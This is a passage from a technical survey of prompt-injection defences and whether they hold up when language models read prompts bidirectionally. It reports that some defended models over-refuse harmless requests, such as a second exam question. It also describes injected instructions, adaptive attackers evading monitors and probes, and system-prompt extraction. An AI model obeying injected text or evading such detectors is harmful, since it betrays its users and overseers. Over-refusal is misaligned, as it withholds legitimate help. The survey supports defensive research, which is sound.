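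Two follow-ups from 2026 agree that the sinks move. In *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged over all heads and layers and found that the sink's position varied orders of magnitude more in LLaDA and Dream than in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On average, it drifted from earlier to later text. Rulli and colleagues instead saw leftward movement in Dream, perhaps because they described individual heads and early layers.

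Myrzakhan and colleagues used the finding to shrink diffusion models, giving less importance to sink tokens when deciding which weights to delete. When they deleted half of LLaDA's weights using one standard pruning method, the model averaged 53.2% on eight tests with their adjustment and 52.7% without it. With a second standard method, the difference was 0.02 points. These results are weak evidence about whether the sinks matter, because the gains are small and the method deletes weights rather than the sink tokens themselves.

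Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, instead gave diffusion models a permanent sink, an added token that attends only to itself but that every other position can attend to. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on HellaSwag, the passage-continuation test, from 35.2% to 48.9%. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 61.3%, and scores on two of the eight tests fell very slightly.

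The added token worked about as well at the end of the text as at the beginning, with HellaSwag scores of 48.2% and 48.9%. It also worked when Zhang and colleagues set its value vector to zero, so that it could contribute no content. A bidirectional model can therefore benefit from a sink without giving text near the front any advantage. The mask also prevents other text from changing this token's state, as a causal mask automatically does for the first token.

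### What survives a change of mask

Full attention over the prompt removes the causal mask's guarantee that later tokens can't change the system prompt's states. In studies of LLaDA and Dream, neither model had a dependable attention sink at the start of its text, so putting a system prompt first doesn't reliably put it next to one.

A bidirectional model could still learn to favour text with low position numbers, much as the fine-tuned Llama did, if its training conversations always open with the system prompt. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues tested only causal models and the studies of sinks didn't examine whether a model follows its system prompt.

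Dream's attention sinks hint that a model can keep positional biases after its causal mask is removed. Dream began as a left-to-right model, and Rulli and colleagues think this is why its sinks depend on position, while those of LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, depend on punctuation. The two models also differ in their training data, how they predict tokens and the order in which they fill in blanks, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. A positional bias in where sinks form also doesn't show that Dream tends to follow opening instructions.

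Other evidence suggests that attention in diffusion models depends less on position in general. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, moved the one useful document among ten to different places in a prompt. The flow of attention moved with it in LLaDA and Dream, but stayed concentrated on the start token in Llama and Qwen. A model like LLaDA might therefore attend to its system prompt wherever the developer puts it, but it might equally attend to a relevant-looking instruction in a document.

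A developer who moves an application from a causal model to LLaDA or Dream should therefore treat putting the system prompt first as a convention that may still help, not as a barrier to attacks. DiffusionGemma keeps the guarantee because it uses causal attention over the prompt. I infer that it may also have kept some learned behavior from the left-to-right model it came from.

### Repeating instructions after untrusted text

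Some developers also repeat the instructions after the untrusted text. For example, the office assistant's software could repeat the user's request for an English summary after the minutes of the residents' meeting. Practitioners call this prompt sandwiching because the untrusted text is between two copies of the task.

Under causal attention, there is a good argument that repeating the prompt helps a model understand it, because the second copy of the request can attend to the document that follows the first. *PARTREP* (2026), which studies which parts of a prompt are worth repeating, calls the copy of a token an "echo" that can draw on the full context. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) describes the effect as two-way information flow in a model whose mask allows only one direction.

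Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this by sending the entire prompt twice to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and fell significantly in none. In the most dramatic case, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference, with five wins, one loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because reasoning often begins by restating the request.

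These accuracy gains don't carry over directly to security. Repeating the whole prompt would also repeat the stray line that asks for French. Sandwiching avoids this by repeating only the trusted part, but the second copy comes after the document, so under causal attention the document can change the copy's hidden states.

The toy model shows the trade-off in the version with a document worth −4 and no residual connections, when a second system prompt, worth 1, is added just before the answer. After one causal layer, the original prompt is still worth 1, but the copy has dropped to −0.5. After two layers, the answer is −0.08, slightly worse than the −0.06 it had without the copy. Under full attention, the copy raises the answer from −0.75 to −0.40 because the average now includes two system prompts instead of one. A trained model can learn to use the copy well, so these numbers don't predict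 which kind of model would benefit more.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested sandwiching as a defence in two left-to-right models, Gemma-4-12B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, on three sets of simulated agent tasks.

| Model | Defence | InjecAgent (basic attacks) | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 1.0 | 39.5 | 53.4 |
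| Gemma | Sandwiching | 0.0 | 34.1 | 56.1 |
| Nemotron | None | 26.7 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| Nemotron | Sandwiching | 7.0 | 6.3 | 11.9 |

Sandwiching helped Nemotron on all three sets, but Gemma improved only a little on AgentDojo and got slightly worse on AgentDyn. It also lowered scores on BFCL, a test of tool use without attacks, from 57% to 33% for Gemma and from 30% to 19% for Nemotron. The training method that Dhouib and colleagues propose, which teaches a model to respond to an injected prompt as it would to a clean one, cut Gemma's AgentDojo rate to 1.0% and left its BFCL score almost unchanged. Dhouib and colleagues fixed their attacks in advance, so attackers who adapt to a defence might do better against any of these.

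With full attention over the prompt, the main argument for repetition disappears, because the original request can already attend to the document. Leviathan and colleagues list combining repetition with PrefixLM, which reads its prompt bidirectionally, as future work. A copy could still help by giving the instruction more weight or putting it closer to the answer, and closeness may matter in diffusion models, which tend to favour nearby text. Dhouib and colleagues' two models both write from left to right, so their figures don't show whether a copy would help LLaDA or Dream. The main argument for repetition still applies to DiffusionGemma, because it reads its prompt causally.

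## Delimiters, role labels and instruction hierarchies

The position of text in a prompt only roughly indicates who wrote it. Delimiters, role labels and per-token marks add that information to the prompt, and training teaches the model which source it should follow when sources conflict. Most of these defences don't explicitly use order, but some still behave differently when later text can change how the model represents earlier text.

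### Delimiters and marked text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways of marking untrusted text. With delimiting, the developer puts a symbol before and after the document and tells the model not to obey anything between the symbols. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a symbol, so "minutes of the meeting" becomes "minutes^of^the^meeting". Encoding rewrites the document in a code such as base64, which a strong model can decode.

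The test set was 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injected instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised them without a defence, the attack success rate was between 50% and 60%. A warning in the system prompt barely changed this, and adding delimiters cut it by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to zero.

Datamarking did not lower accuracy on four ordinary language tests. Encoding greatly reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy, so Hines and colleagues recommend it only for the most capable models. They advise against using delimiters alone because datamarking is also easy to add and works better, and because an attacker who learns the delimiter symbols could imitate them. The models date from 2023 and the attacks were simple, so the ranking of the three methods is more informative than the exact rates.

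The attention mask determines what a pair of delimiters can do. The table is an inference from the definitions of the two masks, not a measurement.

| | Causal attention | Bidirectional attention |
|---|---|---|
| Can the document's states draw on the opening delimiter? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the document's states draw on the closing delimiter? | No | Yes |
| Can the document change the opening delimiter's state? | No | Yes |
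| Can the document change the closing delimiter's state? | Yes | Yes |

Under causal attention, the states at the stray line in the minutes can reflect the opening delimiter but not the closing one. Only later text, including the answer, can use both. Bidirectional attention gives the stray line access to both delimiters, which might help the model represent it as quoted material. But it also lets the document's text change the state at the opening delimiter, which is fixed under causal attention. The closing delimiter's state can depend on the document under either kind of attention, because the delimiter comes after the document. Which effect matters more is an open question, since the spotlighting experiments used only GPT models that write from left to right.

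Datamarking should depend less on the attention mask, because it puts a symbol beside every word. Nearly all of those symbols come after some of the document's text, so causal attention does little to protect them from the document's influence.

Marking may also work for a simpler reason. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a special token every eight characters in an email. Follow-up tests showed that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text, which made the model less likely to act on it. Text is split into tokens before any attention, so this effect should exist under either mask. Its size could still differ, because a bidirectional model can use context on both sides to piece a broken word together.

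### Training on structured queries

A model can also learn what the delimiters mean. StruQ, short for "structured queries", puts the instruction and the data in separate delimited fields and fine-tunes the model on examples in this format. Half the examples are ordinary, and the other half have an extra instruction in the data that the correct response ignores. SecAlign instead uses pairs of responses, training the model to prefer the response to the user's instruction and penalising the response to the injected one.

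In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with a lighter one of their own. A DefensiveToken is an artificial token whose embedding the model's provider trains for security. The developer puts five of them in front of the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The table gives attack success rates (%) on 208 tasks. The optimised attacks used access to the model's weights.

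| Model | Defence | Fixed attacks | Optimised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 51.4 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 0 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 0 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | DefensiveTokens | 0.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 93.3 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | StruQ | 0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SecAlign | 1.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DefensiveTokens | 1.0 | 73.6 |

All three defences nearly eliminated the fixed attacks, but the optimised attacks still succeeded about half the time or more against Qwen.

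The effectiveness of DefensiveTokens depends heavily on their position. In Llama-3.1-8B, five tokens at the start of the input cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 69% to 0.5% and barely changed the quality of the model's answers. Five tokens trained for the end of the input stopped every attack, but the answers' win rate against a reference model fell from 29% to 5%. Llama uses causal attention, so later positions can attend to the tokens at the start, but those tokens can't attend to later positions. This rules out, for Llama, Chen and colleagues' suggestion that tokens at the start do better because they can attend to everything after them.

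Causal attention also keeps the hidden states of these opening tokens the same for every prompt, which suits embeddings that the provider trains once and reuses. With full attention, those states can change depending on the text that follows. A provider could still train such tokens for a bidirectional model, but no one has shown that they would work as well.

StruQ and SecAlign change a model's weights but not its attention mask, so their training procedure doesn't require causal attention. But what the model learns may still involve order. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and measured how often models refused each. The table shows refusal rates, in per cent, on MMLU, a 57-subject test.

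| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

The defended models had apparently learned to treat a task late in the prompt as suspicious. They also reacted to individual words, and adding one harmless word that often appears in attack data raised false refusals by up to 50%.

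The two-question test is hard for these defences because they train a model to ignore something very close to a second task after the first. But users do ask two questions at once, and a model that tracked where text came from would answer both. The habit of ignoring late text comes from the training examples, so a bidirectional model trained on the same examples could learn it too.

### Marking every token

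Delimiters mark only the edges of a document, and the model has to carry that information to every word in between. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that the signal is likely to fade in long inputs. Their alternative adds a mark to each token before the first layer:

h(i, 0) = E(tᵢ) + S(rᵢ)

E(tᵢ) is the usual vector for the token at position i. S(rᵢ) is a learned vector for its source, which can be the system, the user, the data or the model's own output. The method adds only four vectors to the model. Wu and colleagues adapted it from BERT, a bidirectional model that uses segment embeddings for a different purpose, to tell two input passages apart.

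Researchers fine-tuned three versions of Llama-2-13B, one with ordinary text labels, one with special delimiter tokens and one with segment embeddings. The table gives the percentage of indirect injections that each version resisted.

| Training examples | Place of injected text in test | Text labels | Delimiter tokens | Segment embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | End of data | 50.8 | 50.6 | 66.4 |
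| Ordinary | Start and end of data | 47.1 | 50.7 | 61.1 |
| Include attacks | End of data | 92.3 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Include attacks | Start and end of data | 80.5 | 82.9 | 90.3 |

Segment embeddings helped most when the training data contained no attacks. The delimiter model's resistance fell by 16 points when injected text also appeared at the start of the data (last two rows), another sign that training on attacks can teach a model to rely on where injected text appears.

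*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens instead of adding to them. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), a 90-degree rotation. For example, (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). Both pairs have length 5, and they are at right angles because their dot product is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. The same holds for every pair, so the data version of any word is at right angles to its instruction version. Adding a fixed vector doesn't guarantee this, because the resulting angle depends on the word.

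The rotation has no trainable parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use it. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Compared with models that had delimiters and a written explanation of them, rotation cut the average success rate of indirect attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. For direct attacks, the gains were between zero and nine points.

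In the same experiments, segment embeddings performed barely better than delimiters, which conflicts with the results of Wu and colleagues. The models' internal states suggest a possible reason. With either method, a simple classifier could perfectly separate instruction tokens from data tokens at the input. In later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the tokens became about as hard to separate with segment embeddings as with delimiters, while rotation kept them easier to separate. The two groups used different training set-ups, so this may not be the whole explanation.

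A further experiment shows that the rotation itself contributes to the protection. When the researchers gave injected text instruction embeddings instead of data embeddings, the model followed it almost twice as often.

Source marks do not depend on order. With either a causal or a bidirectional attention mask, each position's state before the first layer depends only on its own token and source mark, so no wording in the minutes can change the mark on the system prompt. Zverev and colleagues state that their method suits any model that begins with token embeddings, which includes encoders and masked diffusion models, but they tested it only on models that write from left to right.

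After the first layer, the mask does matter. Under full attention, the system prompt's states can take in information from the document, including its marks. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds the source signal at every layer, on the grounds that marking only the input limits the signal's effect. In a bidirectional model, this would renew each position's mark after attention mixes information across positions. This is an inference, since the method was designed for decoder layers.

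### Training an instruction hierarchy

Source marks show a model where text came from but not what to do when sources disagree. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a ranking in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks text from tools, such as search results. A lower-ranked source may still give instructions if they are compatible with those from higher-ranked sources. For example, a user can ask a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish but can't turn it into a gardening adviser.

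OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. They split compatible requests, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to respond as it would to the full request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never read the lower-ranking one. Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which try to get past a model's safety training, improved by over 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused some harmless requests.

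Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, add a level for developers between system and user, and define the ranking precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set that source i would accept, counting from the highest source down. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

For the office assistant, the user's request limits the acceptable responses to English summaries, while the stray line limits them to French text. No response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the stray line.

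Suppose the minutes instead contained an instruction to add a title in capital letters. An English summary could have such a title, so the model could comply under the formula. Wallace and colleagues are stricter and train their model to ignore every instruction it finds while browsing or using tools. Two models can therefore both follow "the instruction hierarchy" but treat the same document differently.

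Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a password secret or including a certain word. A second model supplied conflicting messages and adjusted them as GPT-5-Mini improved. Some tasks were harmless requests that looked forbidden, so GPT-5-Mini couldn't earn its reward by refusing everything.

| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
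|---|---|---|
| Average resistance on 16 tests | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2 | 11.7 |
| Resistance on OpenAI's internal injection test | 44 | 100 |
| Resistance on CyberSecEval 2 | 88 | 91 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 71 | 66 |

The perfect score on the internal test looks less reassuring given the human attackers' 11.7% success rate. The internal test used a fixed set of attacks, while the human attackers could revise theirs after each failure. A monitor that checked the model's responses reduced their success rate to 7.1%. Prompt sandwiching made the original GPT-5-Mini more resistant but slightly less capable. In the trained model, this and similar additions brought little benefit and reduced ability more, and some made it less resistant.

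The hierarchy ranks instructions by source, so it doesn't need causal attention. Order matters when two instructions of equal rank conflict, because OpenAI's instructions for the monitor say that the later one wins. A bidirectional model could apply that rule too, because it also encodes position. Order also matters in the begin-of-text shortcut described earlier.

A developer can add delimiters to any prompt, but a model learns an instruction hierarchy through training, which stores it in the model's weights. Each new model therefore needs its own hierarchy training unless it inherits the behaviour from a parent model.

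### Labels and style

This training assumes that the model can tell which text has which label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested that assumption with "role probes". They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role labels (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's hidden states. Because only the label varied, the classifier could learn only what the label changed. On new text, it gives the probability that the model represents each token as coming from the user, a tool or another source.

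The researchers then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages under a tool label. Style affected which role the models assigned to the text far more than the label did. The probability of "user" stayed between 76% and 88% in the four models tested, when it should have fallen to about zero if the label determined the role. The probability of "tool" never exceeded 20%. In a closer look at gpt-oss-20b, text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct label, 83% with no labels and 85% under a user label.

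Position had a similar effect for system prompts. The probability of "system" fell steadily as text moved further from the start, and inserting system labels made no difference. This fits the begin-of-text shortcut, though the evidence comes from hidden states rather than outputs. Ye and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when the probes placed the injected text closer to a trusted role.

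This kind of probe reads only one aspect of the hidden states, which might also encode the true label in a form the probe misses. Zverev and colleagues found that a classifier could separate instructions from data in the later layers of an ordinary fine-tuned model, even on prompts designed to rule out clues from wording. The information may be present but have little influence on what the model does.

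All four models generate text from left to right. The opening label came before the text and could affect every state in it, but style still dominated. Bidirectional attention would let the closing label affect those states too, which might strengthen the label's influence but would not remove the stylistic cues.

### How well hierarchies hold

In early tests, models often failed to put the system prompt above the user's message. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation by putting one rule in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message, such as using English in one and French in the other. The models followed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time, but when two rules conflicted, they followed the system prompt's rule in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average.

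Newer models do much better, but unevenly. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 instruction conflicts, five times each. In some conflicts the user contradicted the system prompt, and in others text from a tool contradicted the user. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranked source.

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
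|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Grok's scores show that a model can defend its system prompt well and still follow instructions in a document. The stray line in the minutes is also a hard case. On average, models resisted instructions in tool output to change the language of the response only 45.9% of the time, but they resisted instructions to close other customers' support tickets without permission 94.0% of the time. Models may have learned to recognise dangerous requests without keeping track of who made them, which would explain this pattern, but the benchmark can't confirm this.

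Adding a detailed warning about tool outputs to the system prompt raised average resistance to injected text from 63.4% to 76.2%, but barely changed the weakest models' scores. A model can also pass a conflict without finishing the user's task, because McCauley and colleagues accept a refusal in some scenarios.

Distance between conflicting instructions weakens the hierarchy further. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) inserted harmless conversation between a system instruction and a later, conflicting request. In one test, the system prompt required Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user then asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one inserted exchange and never with eight. When asked directly, it could still identify the conflict almost every time. As with the fine-tuned Llama described earlier, the model broke the rule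 even though causal attention kept the system prompt's hidden states fixed.

Kariyappa and Suh also used the written reasoning of three models to find where they failed. As conversations grew longer, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B increasingly failed to mention the system's rule at all. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often reasoned correctly but then broke the rule in its response. Having the model check for conflicts in a separate step reduced failures on rule-following tasks by 81% to 99%. Against attackers who adapted to the check, it reduced GPT-5.3's failures by 45%. Such a check doesn't depend on the main model's attention mask, but the checking model has its own weaknesses.

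### Diffusion models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published instruction-hierarchy training for a diffusion language model, or a diffusion language model's score on a hierarchy benchmark. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) uses constrained diffusion agents to defend against prompt injection, but its review of earlier work treats hierarchy training and diffusion models as separate subjects.

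Diffusion models may still follow the ranking, despite the lack of results. DiffusionGemma may have kept some of this behaviour from Gemma 4, since the Gemma 4 model in the table above did well on both kinds of conflict. LLaDA wasn't adapted from such a model, so any ranking would have to come from its own training. Running DiffusionGemma and the Gemma 4 model it came from through the same benchmark would show how much of the hierarchy survives the switch to diffusion.

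## Defences that read or adjust attention

Source marks and hierarchy training teach a model how to treat untrusted text. Other defences measure or change the model's attention while it processes a prompt.

A left-to-right model processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, before it writes anything. If the minutes contain a stray line asking for French, some attention heads may shift from the user's request to that line. Software with access to the model's internals can look for this shift before the answer begins, and can also try to reduce it so that the model ignores the line.

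### Measuring the pull of a document

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) named this shift the distraction effect. They measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gave to the instruction in Llama-3-8B. Injected text lowered this attention in certain heads, and attacks with higher success rates lowered the total further. Their detector averages the attention to the instruction over the affected heads and flags the prompt if the average is too low. They found those heads using only 30 generated sentences, with and without a simple injection.

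The choice of the last token depends on causal attention. Under a causal mask, only the last position can attend to the whole prompt, and the model predicts the first word of the answer from it. In a bidirectional model, every position can attend to the whole prompt, so there is no particular reason to expect the last one to summarise it.

Even in left-to-right models, the effect is less general than it first seemed. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) retested the detector on five small models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. It measured AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The average AUROC was 0.97 on short, single-turn prompts but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, where the injected text sits inside long tool outputs.

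One reason may be that attention doesn't always move in the expected direction. On AgentDojo, Kawasaki and Lee found that 42% of Qwen2-1.5B's heads gave the instruction a larger share of attention under attack. The original detector ignores such heads. A classifier that used all heads averaged 0.94 after training on AgentDojo examples, but no more than 0.65 after training on other data. Their AgentDojo set had only 51 samples, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the results suggest that a detector tuned on short prompts may not protect an agent.

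### Telling an injection from a successful one

A detector that rejects every injected prompt also rejects those the model would have handled correctly. The office assistant might have ignored the stray line and summarised the minutes in English, but once the prompt is rejected, the user gets no summary. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict whether the model will follow the injected text.

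BASIS also measures the last prompt token's attention during prefill. For each head, it computes

ρ = I / (I + D + ε)

where I is the attention on the developer's instructions, D is the attention on the data, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to the instructions, 10% to the minutes and 60% to structural tokens, such as role labels. Then ρ is about 0.75. If a stray line moves 20 percentage points from the instructions to the minutes, ρ falls to 0.25.

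Two simple classifiers, called probes, use these ratios. The existence probe learns from clean and attacked prompts to detect whether an injection is present. The breach probe learns only from attacked prompts, which Qin and colleagues label by running the model and checking whether it followed the injection. BASIS rejects a prompt only if both probes exceed their thresholds.

Detecting an injection and predicting whether it will succeed require different evidence. In Qwen3-8B, the existence probe used about 10 heads per task, while the breach probe typically used 100 to 300. Across six models, the existence probe's score poorly predicted which attacks would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.95 for the breach probe.

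Qin and colleagues tested models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families on sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. BASIS and Attention Tracker both averaged a perfect 1.000 at detecting whether an injection was present, but they differed in which prompts they rejected. With the baseline prompt template, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks on sentiment classification. Attention Tracker rejected all 322 of those prompts, while BASIS rejected 12.4% of them. But BASIS let through successful attacks amounting to 1.6% of the 500.

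Averaged over all models and tasks, BASIS caught 93.2% of successful attacks and needlessly rejected 18.4% of unsuccessful ones. Sentiment classification was the easiest task, while the needless rejection rate rose to 30.7% in translation. A single probe trained to predict whether an attack would succeed did almost as well on average, catching 92.9% and needlessly rejecting 18.7%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training to predict attack success, and using two probes adds little.

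Attackers who could see the probe scores did better. In the hardest test, with 50 attacks on Qwen3-8B, 24% succeeded without being rejected, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks. The tasks were also short and didn't involve agents, and Kawasaki and Lee found that the earlier detector failed on tasks that did.

All six models generate text from left to right. Like Attention Tracker, BASIS relies on causal processing at the last prompt token, which it treats as the place where the request and the document compete to determine the answer.

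### Watching the first words of the answer

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, which lets the model write up to 32 tokens and records how much attention each one gives to every token of the document. A small network uses these patterns to classify whether each document token belongs to an injected instruction. After smoothing the classifications over neighbouring tokens, Rennervate flags the document if more than five suspicious tokens occur in a row. It can then delete the suspicious tokens and let the model answer from the remaining text.

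Waiting for more answer tokens raised detection accuracy in Dolly-7B from 81% with one token to 93% with two and 98% with sixteen. In an agent, however, those first tokens might already be part of a command, so the surrounding software would have to hold the command back until the check finished.

On their main test set, Zhong and colleagues report accuracy between 97.9% and 99.6% on five models. Attention Tracker reached 83.2% on the one model they tested it on, despite its perfect ranking in the BASIS tests, so results from different test sets aren't interchangeable. Deleting the flagged text cut attack success on Llama-3-8B from 60.8% to 0.2%. Deletion was less reliable on unfamiliar combinations of tasks, including one where 23.9% of attacks still succeeded. It can also damage legitimate text. When the user's task was grammar correction, a judge preferred the answer from the cleaned text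 to the one from the original in only 2% to 17% of cases, where 50% would mean no loss.

Rennervate's test on ChatGLM-6B, one of the five models, appears to be the only published test of such a defence on a model described as bidirectional. Zhong and colleagues call ChatGLM-6B a prefix decoder, and *GLM-130B* (2022) compares a larger model from the same family to PrefixLM, the design with bidirectional attention over the prompt. Rennervate detected injections in ChatGLM with 99.05% accuracy, and deleting them reduced attack success from 85.9% to 0.1%.

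It's unclear which version of ChatGLM they tested. They say it uses multi-query attention, a memory-saving design that the model card for the original's successor, *ChatGLM2-6B*, lists as a new feature. If they tested ChatGLM2-6B, the prefix-decoder label may not apply, and the result might provide no evidence about bidirectional prompts.

If the label is right, the result would show that this kind of detection can work when the model processes the prompt bidirectionally but still writes the answer in order. Rennervate relies on answer tokens being generated one after another, each attending back to the document. LLaDA and Dream do not generate tokens in such a fixed order, because they can fill in the end of an answer before the beginning.

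### Learning where each head should attend

Attention doesn't seem to measure influence exactly, so a defence may need to do more than increase attention to the trusted instructions. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of automatic grading, compared three defensive instructions and found that the ones that drew more attention didn't always suppress the attack better. It attributes the best one's advantage to its position and framing.

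*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a separate adjustment for each attention head. The application assigns every token to one of three channels, so the model doesn't have to infer where each token came from. The trusted channel normally holds the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own output, while the untrusted channel holds tool outputs. The template channel holds role labels and other structural tokens, usually including the start token that acts as an attention sink.

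Each head then gets a table of nine numbers, one for each pairing of a channel that attends with a channel it attends to. The attention step becomes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M + log σ(g))V

where g is the number for the relevant pair and σ squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1. Adding log σ(g) to a score multiplies the unnormalised weight by σ(g), and softmax then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. For example, a head might give equal weight to the user's request and the stray line. If their gates are 1 and 0.1, the weights change from one half each to 10/11 and 1/11.

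Shilov and colleagues trained only these gates, using pairs of answers in which the preferred answer follows the user and the other follows the injection. For Llama-3.3-70B, they trained 46,080 gate values, compared with 349 million parameters for SecAlign, the preference-training method described earlier. The table compares the two defences on that model, with results in per cent. The first row gives the highest success rate among several attacker models, each trained against a different target.

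| Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest trained attacker, success | 99 | 82 | 1 |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 23.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| AgentDojo, user's task completed under attack | 36.2 | 63.9 | 52.4 |
| AgentDyn, attack success | 18.5 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| AgentDyn, user's task completed under attack | 30.9 | 38.3 | 18.4 |
| MMLU-Pro with five worked examples, accuracy | 56.3 | 16.1 | 54.8 |

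The gates gave the strongest protection in every security test, but on AgentDyn they also made the agent much less useful. SecAlign's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, fell sharply because the model tended to answer one of the worked examples instead of the final question. The gates avoided that problem, perhaps because they have so few adjustable numbers that they are less able to learn shortcuts from narrow training data.

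Results were similar on GPT-OSS-20B, where the strongest trained attacker succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. Attackers with full access to the weights could still succeed, but they needed roughly three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate as they did against the undefended model.

Giving each head its own gates makes the defence more effective. When Shilov and colleagues reduced attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head of GPT-OSS-20B, the agent completed 60.8% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, but 11.1% of attacks succeeded. With the learned gates, it completed 59.6% of tasks, and only 1.1% of attacks succeeded. Most heads had learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority attended to it more. With only that minority's gates active, the model told the user about injected instructions in 28.2%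 of cases, up from 11.0% without any gates. With all the gates active, it did so in only 3.1%, so the full defence makes the model less likely both to follow an attack and to report one.

Both models are decoder-only. The gate formula doesn't require a causal mask, since it only adds a number to each attention score, but the gate values were learned under one. With a causal mask, a trusted token can attend to untrusted text only if the text comes before it. Training therefore sets the gate between those channels mostly according to how much the answer should attend to the document, and never according to how much a system prompt should attend to a document that follows it. A bidirectional model would probably need to learn its own gate values.

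### The indirect path through trusted text

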